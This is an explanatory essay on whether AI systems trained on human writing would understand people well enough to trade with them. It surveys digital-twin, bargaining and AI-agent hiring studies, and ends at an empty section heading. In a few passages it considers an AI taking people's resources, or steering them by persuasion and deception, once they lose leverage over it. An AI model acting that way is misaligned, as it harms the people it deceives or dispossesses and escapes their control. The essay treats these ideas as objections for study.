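# Would AI trained on human data understand people and find them worth dealing with?

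## Why would training on human writing make an AI deal with people?

Researchers who expect AI systems to become far more capable than humans disagree about how those systems would treat people. Some hope the systems would trade with people. An AI could pay people to do some of the things it wants done, and if it gained more that way than by pushing them aside, it would have a reason to let them live and keep their property. The usual reply is "we don't trade with ants," meaning that a party that is strong and clever enough doesn't need to bargain with a weak one.

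One answer to the ant remark is based on the material used to train today's AI. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, and people have never had anything like that for ants. A system trained on so much human writing might be able to talk to people and predict them with very little effort, which would make dealing with them more likely to be worthwhile. This answer extends a 2023 argument that does not cover training.

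### Why people do not trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies where AI is heading, took the remark literally and asked what stops people from trading with ants. She thinks the unspoken explanation is that ants have nothing people want, people can do anything ants can do, and people could just take anything valuable that ants had. She considers this explanation broadly wrong.

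Her first complaint is that trade usually creates value, while the argument treats it as a swap of two objects with fixed values. In such a swap, the stronger party would always do better by taking both. But in most trades, one party needs something done, another is well placed to do it, and the work benefits the first more than it burdens the second. Force is a poor way to get that kind of value. A person who destroys an ant colony can keep the soil and a few crumbs, but can't get the ants to clean the pipes.

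Grace lists many jobs that suit ants, such as cleaning pipes, chasing insects off crops, digging tunnels, carrying adhesive to a crack, and checking inside a wall for smoke. Ants could also trade by agreeing to leave a kitchen, which would save the householder the effort of killing them.

She then works out a price. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if the ants accept sugar. She raises this to $5, because foraging ants usually collect more than they eat and might want more than subsistence to stop foraging. She bases her estimate of the work on meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If they need three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), they move about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a torn-up bread roll, or about 50 grams.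 So a colony could clean that floor for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

The two prices are closer than they look, because one is per day and the other per hour. A person who could sweep the floor in eight minutes would be cheaper than the ants. Grace also doesn't say how many ants it takes to strip the bandicoot. But she picked the cafeteria as one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people. Her argument requires only one job that ants could do for less than it is worth, and cleaning the inside of a pipe is a good candidate.

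According to Grace, people can't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell a colony what they would like it to do, or get it to recognise that it would receive something in return. She allows that ants may also lack the necessary concepts, as well as the memory and stable identity that an ant would need to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Her use of "communication" therefore includes abilities that most people would call intelligence. Still, a simple deal would not require much. If people could convey only that the colony would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would be better off.

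The main obstacle to trading with ants is that people can't communicate with them, but AI systems can communicate with people. Grace considers the objection that an advanced AI might find people as hopeless to talk to as people find ants, because people couldn't understand most of its concepts. She doubts that productive trade requires understanding all of them, since even being able to tell an ant "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful.

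Grace also limits her conclusion, because ants can do many things that people cannot, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people do. People would then be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to people. Grace does not assume that this will happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, and she thinks people might keep some niche uses for a while. Even a creature with no skills would have something to trade, since it could offer to get out of the way.

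### What cheap communication changes

Suppose that sweeping the cafeteria takes a person half an hour, which costs $17.50 at Grace's rate, and that the colony would do it for $5 in sugar. Hiring the ants then creates $12.50 of value a day. This is the gain from trade, the extra value that two parties create by exchanging. The price determines how they divide it. At $5 the cafeteria keeps all of it, and at $15 most of it goes to the ants. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes the same point about people and AI: trade theory shows that both sides benefit, but not how they share the benefits.

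The gain has to be weighed against the transaction cost, which is the cost of finding a partner, explaining the task, agreeing terms, checking the work and enforcing the deal. If this came to more than $12.50 a day, the cafeteria would do better to hire a person. Nobody knows how to do most of these things with ants.

Legibility, in the sense that matters here, is how cheaply one party can understand, predict and communicate with another, and the question is how legible people are to an AI. Greater legibility lowers the transaction cost. It does not make the other party's work any more valuable. If G is the gain from trade and T the transaction cost, an exchange is worth making only when

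G > T

and Grace and the people who make the ant remark are mostly talking about different sides of this inequality. Her claim is that between people and ants G is positive and T is prohibitive. Theirs is that between a powerful AI and people G will be close to zero. Both claims could be true. And G > T is not enough to produce a trade, because a party that can take what it wants for less than the price has no need to buy it.

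### Where a language model's knowledge of people comes from

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict each word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it in a vast body of text, most of it written by people. The network assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. It does this over trillions of words. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe one common method, in which people rate the model's answers to questions and engineers adjust the model towards the answers that the raters prefer. Other kinds of post-training,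 in which human writing plays a smaller part, reward a model for completing tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

People's wants and beliefs shape what they write, so a network probably learns about people during pretraining even though it isn't instructed to. For example, a tenant might write to a landlord who has ignored two earlier letters. A network will predict the next sentence of the new letter better if it keeps track of what the tenant wants, what the landlord already knows and how angry the tenant has become. Training on billions of documents should therefore produce a good working model of human behaviour, at least of the behaviour that people put into writing.

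People understand ants well enough to poison them with bait, but they can't trade with ants because an ant cannot take up an offer. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, the host Daniel Filan observes that one can get ants to go somewhere by leaving food there. His guest Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, replies that this is not coordination, because ants have no conception of an agent who is putting the food in different places. People do have that conception, and they would understand offers, wages and threats whatever data developers had used to build the AI. Training on human writing gives the AI an understanding of people from the start. An AI without it could presumably study people and learn their languages, but that would take time and effort. So training on human writing can at most make trade easier and make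 it possible sooner.

### The argument in five steps

Put in full, the language-model version of Grace's reply runs as follows.

1. The model learned from human text.
2. So it understands people. It can work out what they want and believe, predict much of what they will do, and talk to them in their own languages.
3. So dealing with them is cheap. The AI spends little on explaining a task, settling a price or judging who will keep a promise.
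4. So it deals with them. When people have something useful to offer, the AI pays for it, and does not take it, do without it or build a machine to supply it.
5. Later systems will be the same. More capable successors will keep this understanding of people, and will go on dealing with them.

Grace states part of step 2, that AI can communicate with people, and a modest form of step 3, that the barrier that rules out trade with ants is therefore absent. She doesn't explain why AI can communicate, and her readers hardly needed an explanation, because ChatGPT had been out for six weeks. She leans towards step 4, since she doesn't expect people to become useless to AI so easily, but with the limit described above. The extension adds steps 1 and 5. It also adds the stronger versions of steps 2 and 3, in which an AI can not only talk to people but also predict them, and dealing with them takes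 little effort.

Step 1 explains why an artificial system should understand people at all, and it suggests that the understanding would be broad, since the text is broad. It also creates a weakness that Grace's version does not have. Grace says only that AI will be able to communicate with people. The extension attributes that ability to training on human writing, so it needs step 5 to address whether developers will keep training that way, or whether the ability will survive if they stop.

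In step 2, an AI "understands" people if it can predict them well, whether or not it resembles them. A more familiar hope is that models trained on human data will pick up human feelings and values along with language, and will therefore treat people decently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject that hope in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online material for their book. Predicting many different people is a different task from being one person, they say, so learning to do it should not be expected to make a model much like a human. If they are right, the hope about values is weaker, but the trade argument is compatible with their point, because its first three steps require only good prediction, and a completely indifferent AI could still find it profitable to pay people.

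No prominent writer appears to defend all five steps. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, surveys arguments that humans and AI will remain partners even when AI is far better at every task. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that the supply of AI is limited, so well-paid work may remain for people. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman thinks that people's care for other people gives them a lasting advantage. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subordinate because humans set its goals, while the economist Robin Hanson relies on laws that all parties accept. Others, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, think the outcome depends entirely on whether the AI cares about humans. None of these arguments depends on what models learn from human text.

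Salib and Goldstein make the most developed argument for trade. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property, so that AIs and people would both have more to gain from repeated exchange than from conflict. They credit current models with a strong grasp of what other agents believe and want, but they use this to explain why AI could become a dangerous opponent, not why it would trade.

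Assadi comes closest to making the full argument. In *The case for AI property rights*, he repeats Grace's explanation that people do not trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them, and concludes that this barrier is irrelevant to AI, which can communicate. He adds that current AIs do not seem to have a particularly alien culture. He also names text from the internet as one of the two most important sources of data for leading models, but in a passage about how fast AI could improve itself, and he does not connect it with trade. The connection comes up briefly in the AXRP interview, where Filan suggests that future AIs might coordinate by running accurate simulations of one another, which people could not do. Assadi thinks people might be able to join in, and mentions as one way to "just train something on human data".

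But Assadi's main argument does not rely on the five steps or assume that AIs would want to hire anyone. He suggests that people might do no work and live off what they own, and that AIs would leave their property alone because robbing one group of owners would make every other owner, including each AI, less secure. The cost of employing people hardly matters to this argument, but communication does, because it allows people to belong to the same system of property as the AIs.

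### Where the objections fall

Step 1 is true of today's language models. Step 2 is open to doubt because much of what people do is never written down, and a model that predicts people well on average may still be wrong about the particular person it is dealing with.

Filan raises an objection to step 3 in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). He imagines an AI that wants someone to sweep its server racks. The racks are so finely optimised that the sweeper can touch only certain parts and must use different brooms in different places, and explaining all this to a person takes more effort than the sweeping is worth. Salib agrees that transaction costs can prevent such trades. Even an AI that understood people perfectly would face this problem, because the limit is how much the sweeper can absorb. Filan's suggestion about simulations, in the Assadi interview, is also an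 objection to step 3. If AIs can make agreements with each other in ways that people cannot, the transaction costs of dealing with people could be high by comparison, even if they are low by the standards of human business.

Most objections are to step 4, and they take two forms. The first is that people will have too little to sell. Grace's own limit is an example, as is Salib and Goldstein's caveat that the most powerful systems may not need anything from humans. Comparative advantage means that a party can have something worth selling even if it is worse at everything, but the pay may be too low to live on. Mohseni argues from a game-theoretic model that an AI with no care for people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only while they have leverage over it, either because it depends on what they supply or because they can harm its interests enough. Being easy to understand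 does not give people either kind of leverage.

The other objection to step 4 is that an AI might get what it wants from people without giving anything in return. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that nobody has to trade with people they can force to produce what they want, or whose resources they can take. People own dogs and horses even though they understand them far better than they understand ants. An AI that can predict people could also get its way by persuading or deceiving them. If this objection is right, step 2 weakens the case for step 4, because the better an AI understands people, the more easily it can take from them or steer them.

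Step 5 is uncertain whichever way developers build more capable systems. If they keep starting from human text, increasing amounts of post-training may erode what the model learned from it. Systems that instead learn by self-play, competing against copies of themselves in games or tasks, may never acquire a detailed picture of people.

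## How well do language models understand people?

Researchers separately test at least three abilities involved in understanding people, and models are much better at some than at others. Step 2 of the argument treats them as a single ability. Comprehension is following what people say and working out what they mean. Group prediction is forecasting how a population will respond on average. Individual prediction is forecasting what one person will do. An employer would use comprehension to explain a job, group prediction to estimate what wage will attract enough applicants, and individual prediction to pick an applicant who will turn up every morning.

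### Understanding what people say

Today's models are good at understanding what people say. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built an AI system that interviews people aloud, and had it talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The system followed a script from an earlier research project, with broad questions about people's lives and opinions, and made up follow-up questions based on each person's answers. In pilot tests, its transcripts were as useful for predicting people's answers to other questions as transcripts from trained human interviewers.

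The researchers then gave the transcripts to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as each person would. They have since repeated this with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The interviews contain a direct answer to only about one survey question in ten, but they give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being enrolled in school but never says whether they have a supervisor at work, the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job, and therefore no supervisor. Such inferences depend on general knowledge of how people live, which a model could plausibly get from reading a lot of what people write.

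### Predicting how groups behave

The largest test of group prediction is a study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in all. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that look good. In a typical experiment, researchers show some participants a message, ask everyone the same question, and measure the message's effect as the difference in average answers between those who saw it and those who did not. The 70 experiments yielded 469 such effects.

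To predict an effect, Ashokkumar and colleagues invented participants and gave GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, a short profile of each. The profiles listed age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz. They then gave the model the message and the question, and asked it to estimate how such a person would answer. They repeated this for many profiles, with and without the message, and the difference between the two averages was the predicted effect. For example, if the invented participants averaged 4.6 on a seven-point scale with the message and 4.2 without it, the predicted effect would be 0.4.

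The 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a strong correlation between the predicted and real effects. It was 0.85 across 476 effects, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the published study, GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts of the same results.

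A model that had read about an experiment could repeat the result without understanding anyone. The researchers therefore separately checked experiments that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation was still high for these (0.90 in the working paper). So GPT-4 was not just repeating results it had read, although it had probably read about many similar experiments.

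GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects would be. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that its predictions were about twice as large as the actual effects. The correlation does not reveal this error, because doubling every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged. Halving the predictions would roughly correct the error, but the error is known only because real people took part in the experiments. Human forecasters exaggerate too, as taz points out, and combining their forecasts with the model's gave better predictions than either did alone.

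These experiments are a fairly easy test, since they mostly measure what Americans say after reading something. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 very large studies, including field experiments. The correlations were lower, but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Models also have more trouble with effects that differ between people or situations. *The AI interviewer*, a study of interviews run by language models, describes an attempt by Cui and colleagues to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. They recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on another factor. For example, a discount might attract poorer customers but put off richer ones. To predict an interaction like this, a model has to know which people will respond differently, which is part of what it needs to predict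 individuals.

GPT-4 picked up its knowledge of human behaviour from general training, but Binz and colleagues built a model called Centaur specifically to predict behaviour. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and trained it further on data from 160 psychology experiments. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of simulating people with language models, reports that Centaur outperformed existing cognitive models, the formal descriptions, usually equations, that psychologists write to explain how people learn and choose. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the extra training also improved predictions about people and experiments that were not in the training data. This suggests that records of people's behaviour in experiments contain something that a model does not fully learn from ordinary text.

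### Tracking what people believe about each other

Dealing with people also involves keeping track of what they believe, including what they wrongly believe. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone with a theory of mind expects Sally to look in the basket when she returns. A language model has probably seen this story many times, so passing the test proves little. A better test would use the mistakes that real people make about each other.

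Wang and colleagues used a 2020 survey in which 1,056 Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Each side thought the other was roughly twice as negative as it was, exaggerating by 24 to 38 points. The researchers had six models answer as the participants and checked whether the models reproduced these exaggerations. GPT-4.1-mini was off by 45 points on average, and the later GPT-5.4 by 23. The most accurate model, Qwen3.8-27B, was off by 16 points, about half the average exaggeration.

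*Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* found a different mistake. The researchers asked models to predict how much people in 125 countries think others support climate action. They expected the predictions to improve most when they told the models how willing people in each country actually were to contribute. This helped Claude and Llama, but GPT and Gemini got worse because they gave that information too much weight. Their mistake is similar to expecting Sally to look in the box, because they relied too much on the facts when the question was about what people believed.

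### Predicting a particular person

Researchers usually test how well language models predict individuals by using digital twins, which are models given data about a particular person and asked to answer questions as that person would. Toubia and colleagues built a public dataset for this, Twin-2K-500, by asking 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They gave a model some of each person's answers and had it predict others it had not seen. The twins were 71.7% accurate. Because people don't always answer consistently, participants also answered some questions twice. The twins' accuracy was about 88% of the accuracy of predicting people's later answers from their earlier ones.

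That sounds close to human consistency, but a model can score well while knowing nothing about the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, went back to 1,784 of the same participants with 19 new studies, and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. They calculated accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between person and twin) / (range of the scale)

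so if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows how well the twins pick out those who give higher answers than others.

| Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1, told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
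| GPT-4.1, given 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1, given answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the twins over 500 of a person's answers raised their accuracy by only 0.014 compared with giving them no information about the person. It improved the correlation more, but only to 0.197, which means that the twins account for about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any setup was 0.232. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT, perhaps because Centaur is built on a weaker model, Llama.

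Park and colleagues had much more success with the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Guessing the most common answer to each question would be right 59.3% of the time, and simulations based on demographic facts were right 60.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 72.8% when the simulations used a person's interview and their answers to other survey questions. People's own answers two weeks later matched their first answers 79.5% of the time, so these simulations closed two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. In a version that used only the interview, removing 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy slightly, from 69.4% to 67.1%.

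The questions probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. The General Social Survey asks about religion, politics, family and work, and someone who has talked about their life for two hours has usually said something relevant. Peng and colleagues asked people about less familiar things, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The newer model may also have helped Park and colleagues.

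But even their simulations did badly on the task that most resembles trade. Participants played five economic games for real money, choosing how much to give a stranger, whether to trust a partner, or how much to put into a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Simulations based only on demographic facts missed by 0.27, so the interviews and surveys did not reduce the error. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21.

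Models are also only modestly accurate at predicting individuals outside the United States. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* tested how well 27 models predicted the reactions of 1,511 Serbian participants to social media content. The models scored 0.29 at predicting whether someone would like or dislike the content, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An older kind of program, which learned from examples to link words with reactions, scored 0.36. The researchers conclude that the models relied on the content and were not really simulating the person.

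A record of a person's past choices can help a good deal more if researchers use it well. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made twins of 500 people from their film ratings. The twins' predictions for other films had a correlation of 0.35 with the real ratings, which rose to 0.41 when the prompt included more of each person's ratings. The researchers then used the twins to learn how opinions of different films go together, and applied that pattern to each person's real ratings of other films. This raised the correlation to 0.52. Twins' answers can evidently show how people's tastes fit together even when they are wrong about the individual.

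### Right on average and wrong about everyone

A model can predict a group perfectly without giving us any information about its individual members. Suppose researchers ask four people for the lowest payment they would accept for an afternoon's work, and a model predicts their answers.

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | $20 | $40 | $60 | $80 | $50 |
| Prediction | $40 | $80 | $20 | $60 | $50 |

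The model's predictions have the same average and spread as the real answers, but the prediction for each person is wrong by at least $20, and the correlation between predictions and real answers is zero. Suppose that a friendlier description of the job would lower everyone's answer by $5, and that the model predicts this. It would get a perfect result on the kind of test that Ashokkumar and colleagues ran.

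Wang and colleagues found something close to this in Twin-2K-500. They reconstructed 12 experiments on judgement and choice, each of which compared two versions of a question. For each one, they checked whether the twins reproduced the average difference between the versions. They then checked whether the twins could predict who would be above or below the average for the version they saw, using the correlation

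ρ = Corr(Y − E[Y | T], Ŷ − E[Ŷ | T])

Here Y is a person's answer, Ŷ is the twin's answer, and T is the version of the question. E[Y | T] and E[Ŷ | T] are the average human and twin answers to that version. Subtracting these averages removes the effect of the version and leaves only the differences between individuals.

One experiment tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among twins, a fairly good match, but ρ was only 0.003. The median ρ across the experiments was 0.028. The averages were not always right either. In an experiment on sunk costs (money already spent that people can't get back), the twins' average moved in the opposite direction from the human average.

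This test is hard in some ways, because people may answer such questions differently on another day, and no model could predict that variation. The twins also ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is no longer new. In the survey of Democrats and Republicans, where knowing someone's party should help, GPT-5.4 reached an average ρ of 0.22. Newer models were closer to the group results in all three families that Wang and colleagues compared, while the individual correlations rose in two families and fell slightly in the third. Individual prediction may depend more on the data than on the model, since even a very capable model can't use facts about a person that it wasn't given.

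### Errors that lean in one direction

Not all of the models' errors cancel out over a large group. One of the most persistent is hyper-rationality, the tendency to expect people to be better informed and more calculating than they are. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins, models that simulate particular people, tended to answer factual questions perfectly even when the people they represented did not. The twins also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular.

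The twins did show some human biases, but mainly those that are famous among psychologists. For example, people often stick with the default option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment, but not in a new one that Peng and colleagues designed. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment, so in cases like this the twins seem to reflect published research on people more than how people actually behave.

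Hyper-rationality also explains much of the failure on the economic games. The simulations in Park and colleagues' study favoured the most profitable choices more than real people did, and information from interviews and surveys did not correct this. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' choices in the same games. That model instead overestimated how much people would contribute.

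Other errors are easier to reduce. Peng and colleagues' twins varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers also described people as fair and trustworthy more often than real people's answers did. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or political views far from the centre. When Park and colleagues combined interviews with surveys, they roughly halved seven of the eight distortions they measured, including the lack of variation but not hyper-rationality.

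### How legible people are to today's models

Much of the information a model needs to predict an individual's answers has to come from that person. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Once a model has that information, it can keep answering new questions without the person's help. Peng and colleagues found that a summary of about 13,000 characters worked about as well as the full 128,000-character record. Whether such simulations could replace the people they imitate is a separate question.

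The evidence supports the modest version of step 2, which is all that Grace's reply to the ant remark requires. A language model can talk to people, follow what they mean, and ask sensible questions when it needs more information. It can also roughly predict how large groups will respond, at least in the United States, although it needs real data to judge the size of the response. The stronger version, in which an AI can predict the particular person it is dealing with, has much less support. Today's models start with little information about any individual and have to get it by asking or observing. That information predicts a person's opinions better than it predicts what the person will do when money is at stake.

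## Does understanding people make them cheap to deal with?

Suppose an AI wants somebody to sweep around its server racks. It has to find a willing person, explain the job, agree on the pay, check the result, and have some recourse if the sweeper takes the money and leaves. The transaction cost is the cost of doing these five things. Understanding people should help most with finding, explaining and agreeing, which are largely talk. It should help less with checking, because the AI has to know whether the floor was swept, and with enforcement, which depends on courts, reputations and who is holding the money.

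Companies and researchers have begun to observe some of these difficulties by letting AI agents run shops, haggle over second-hand goods and hire staff. In every case the agents acted for human owners, who supplied the money and often some help. The experiments are therefore evidence of how easily an AI can deal with people when told to, but little evidence of whether an AI with its own goals would choose to.

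### Finding someone

Finding willing people is already easy and inexpensive. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs to people and pay them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 listings visible on one day that month. The listings had attracted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing, and the median payment was $25 per worker. At least 99 of the listings were posted through software connections rather than the ordinary web page, although a person may have been directing the software.

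Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, including the hiring. When its café needed a barista, the agent in charge posted the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Another agent, Luna, set up a shop called Andon Market and hired two full-time workers. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that Luna also found painters on Yelp, a review site. Luna had more trouble with other parts of the business. It failed to schedule any staff for opening day, SFist (2026) reports. According to Good Morning America, the shop had sold $2,000 of goods by April, after spending about $15,000 on stock, and was paying around $7,500 a month in rent.

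Attracting 29 applicants is easier than picking the right one, because picking requires predicting individuals, which is what today's models do worst. Long lists can also confuse them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents ordered meals and hired contractors for invented customers, and other AI agents did the selling. The researchers measured each customer's gain, the value of what they got minus the price. When given only the three best matches, buying agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result.

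With ordinary search results, customers gained less when the list of businesses was longer. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, their gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o buying for them, by 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few sellers however many they could see. Agents that talked to sellers competently were often bad at deciding which sellers to talk to. These models are now old, and their successors may well search better.

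### Explaining the job

In his AXRP interview, Peter Salib suggested the sweeping job as work that an AI might hire a person to do. Daniel Filan objected that the racks might be too complicated to explain to the sweeper, and Salib conceded that this kind of difficulty can prevent a trade. More generally, Filan suspects that a very advanced AI would have thoughts too complex for a person to grasp, and would have to simplify whatever it wanted to convey.

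Another of Salib's examples makes it possible to work out how much explanation a job will bear. Alice, a tax lawyer, bills her clients $2,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, a tax preparer, would take an hour and charge $300. By hiring Betty, Alice frees time worth $1,000 and comes out $700 ahead, as long as Betty needs no instructions. But $700 buys only 21 minutes of Alice's time. If she has to spend longer than that finding papers and answering Betty's questions, she should do her taxes herself. In general, hiring pays only when

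e < t − w/v

where e is the time the employer spends explaining, t is the time the employer would need to do the job, w is the total wage, and v is the value of an hour of the employer's time.

Salib uses the example to argue that an AI could be better than people at everything and still want to hire them, because its own time would be so valuable. The inequality limits this argument, because explaining uses up the same valuable time that Alice is trying to save. If her time became ten times as valuable, hiring help would be worthwhile with up to 29 minutes of explanation instead of 21, but never with more than the 30 minutes that her taxes would take her.

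The limit on how long an explanation can take is higher when the work repeats. If one conversation prepared Betty to do Alice's taxes for ten years, it could last three and a half hours and still be worthwhile for Alice. Similarly, a sweeper who learns the racks once can sweep them every night. An AI that understands people can also explain things efficiently, by skipping what a sweeper already knows and avoiding instructions that people tend to misread.

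The AI can't increase how much a person can take in, but it may not need to. It could handle the complicated part itself and just light up each patch of floor as the sweeper reaches it. Navigation apps guide drivers in much the same way, and the drivers don't have to know why the route has changed.

Grace similarly replies that useful deals need few shared concepts. RentAHuman supports her on a small scale. Workers there see a description of the task but not its purpose, and some jobs are as simple as making a delivery or following an Instagram page. In Grace's own example, ants leave a house so that nobody kills them. Even this deal takes some understanding. The householder would gain little if the ants came back a week later, so they would have to understand that the deal was meant to last. People would easily understand that. Her reply therefore works well for jobs whose result is easy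 to describe. Filan's objection has more force for work inside systems that AIs have designed for themselves, and such work may become more common.

### Waiting for an answer

People would also be slow to deal with, even if both sides understood every word. To a system that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, waiting one minute for an answer would be like waiting nearly 17 hours is for us, and an eight-hour shift would be like 333 days.

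The usual reply is that the AI can do other work while it waits. A language model does no computing between messages, so the chips that produced its question can work on something else until the answer comes. An AI could also send questions to a thousand people at once. Waiting is a serious problem only if something important can't go ahead without the answer. The speed gap is therefore a good reason to keep people out of urgent decisions, but a much weaker reason not to hire them to inspect a bridge, where the physical work takes hours anyway.

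Speed matters more when people have to compete with machines for the same job. Bansal and colleagues tested whether the order in which offers arrived affected which one a buying agent accepted. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, and the researchers estimated that answering first gave a 10 to 30 times advantage. A person who needed ten minutes to write a quote would probably lose to an AI that needed two seconds, even if the person's quote was better.

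All the sellers in that market were AIs, so the experiment did not test this directly. Preferring early offers is also the buyer's mistake, because the customer gets a worse deal. A more sensible agent would wait whenever a better offer was likely enough to justify the delay.

### Agreeing terms

An AI can settle terms without understanding any particular person. It can post a price and see who applies, as with the listings on RentAHuman. For that it needs only a rough idea of what people will accept, which it can get by predicting how groups respond. Bargaining with one person takes more understanding, because the AI has to judge how much that person wants the deal.

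*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models in the same trading game. The researchers recruited 216 Americans to play in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1. If one player valued blue chips at 20 cents and another valued them at 90, both could gain by swapping blue for green. The players took turns to propose trades, nine in each game, and the people kept their gains as real money. The researchers then gave language models the same starting positions.

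In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the maximum possible gain and the language models up to 62%. The models made generous offers that other models usually accepted, while people made offers that looked fair and were refused more often.

A program written specially for the game, which had learned nothing from human writing, did better than either, reaching 74% to 80% across the versions. It assumed that players accept any trade that leaves them better off, and used each acceptance or refusal to narrow down what the chips were worth to the other players. So a player can bargain very well without a broad understanding of people, at least in a game with simple rules.

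But each kind of player played only against its own kind. The program made selfish offers to copies of itself, which never rejected them as unfair. People might have rejected some of those offers as unfair, even if accepting would have made them slightly richer. Knowledge of people would be most useful in that situation, which the experiment did not include.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied AI buyers and sellers in a supply chain, with 240 negotiations for each model at each retail price. The agents were good at finding deals that created value but slow to agree on them. Using a more capable model as the buyer tended to produce a more even split, but did not necessarily get the buyer more.

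For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in December 2025, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and which of their own belongings they wanted to sell. Agents based on Claude then bargained with one another on the employees' behalf, without human intervention. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Few people would spend an hour haggling over $22, so bargaining that takes people very little time can bring about trades that would otherwise not be worth the trouble. Almost half of the employees who answered said they would pay for such a service, though they were volunteers from an AI company and had each received $100 to spend.

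One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had judged his taste correctly but apparently didn't know what he owned. A model can learn a lot about a person from a short interview and still miss an important fact.

### Checking what people say and do

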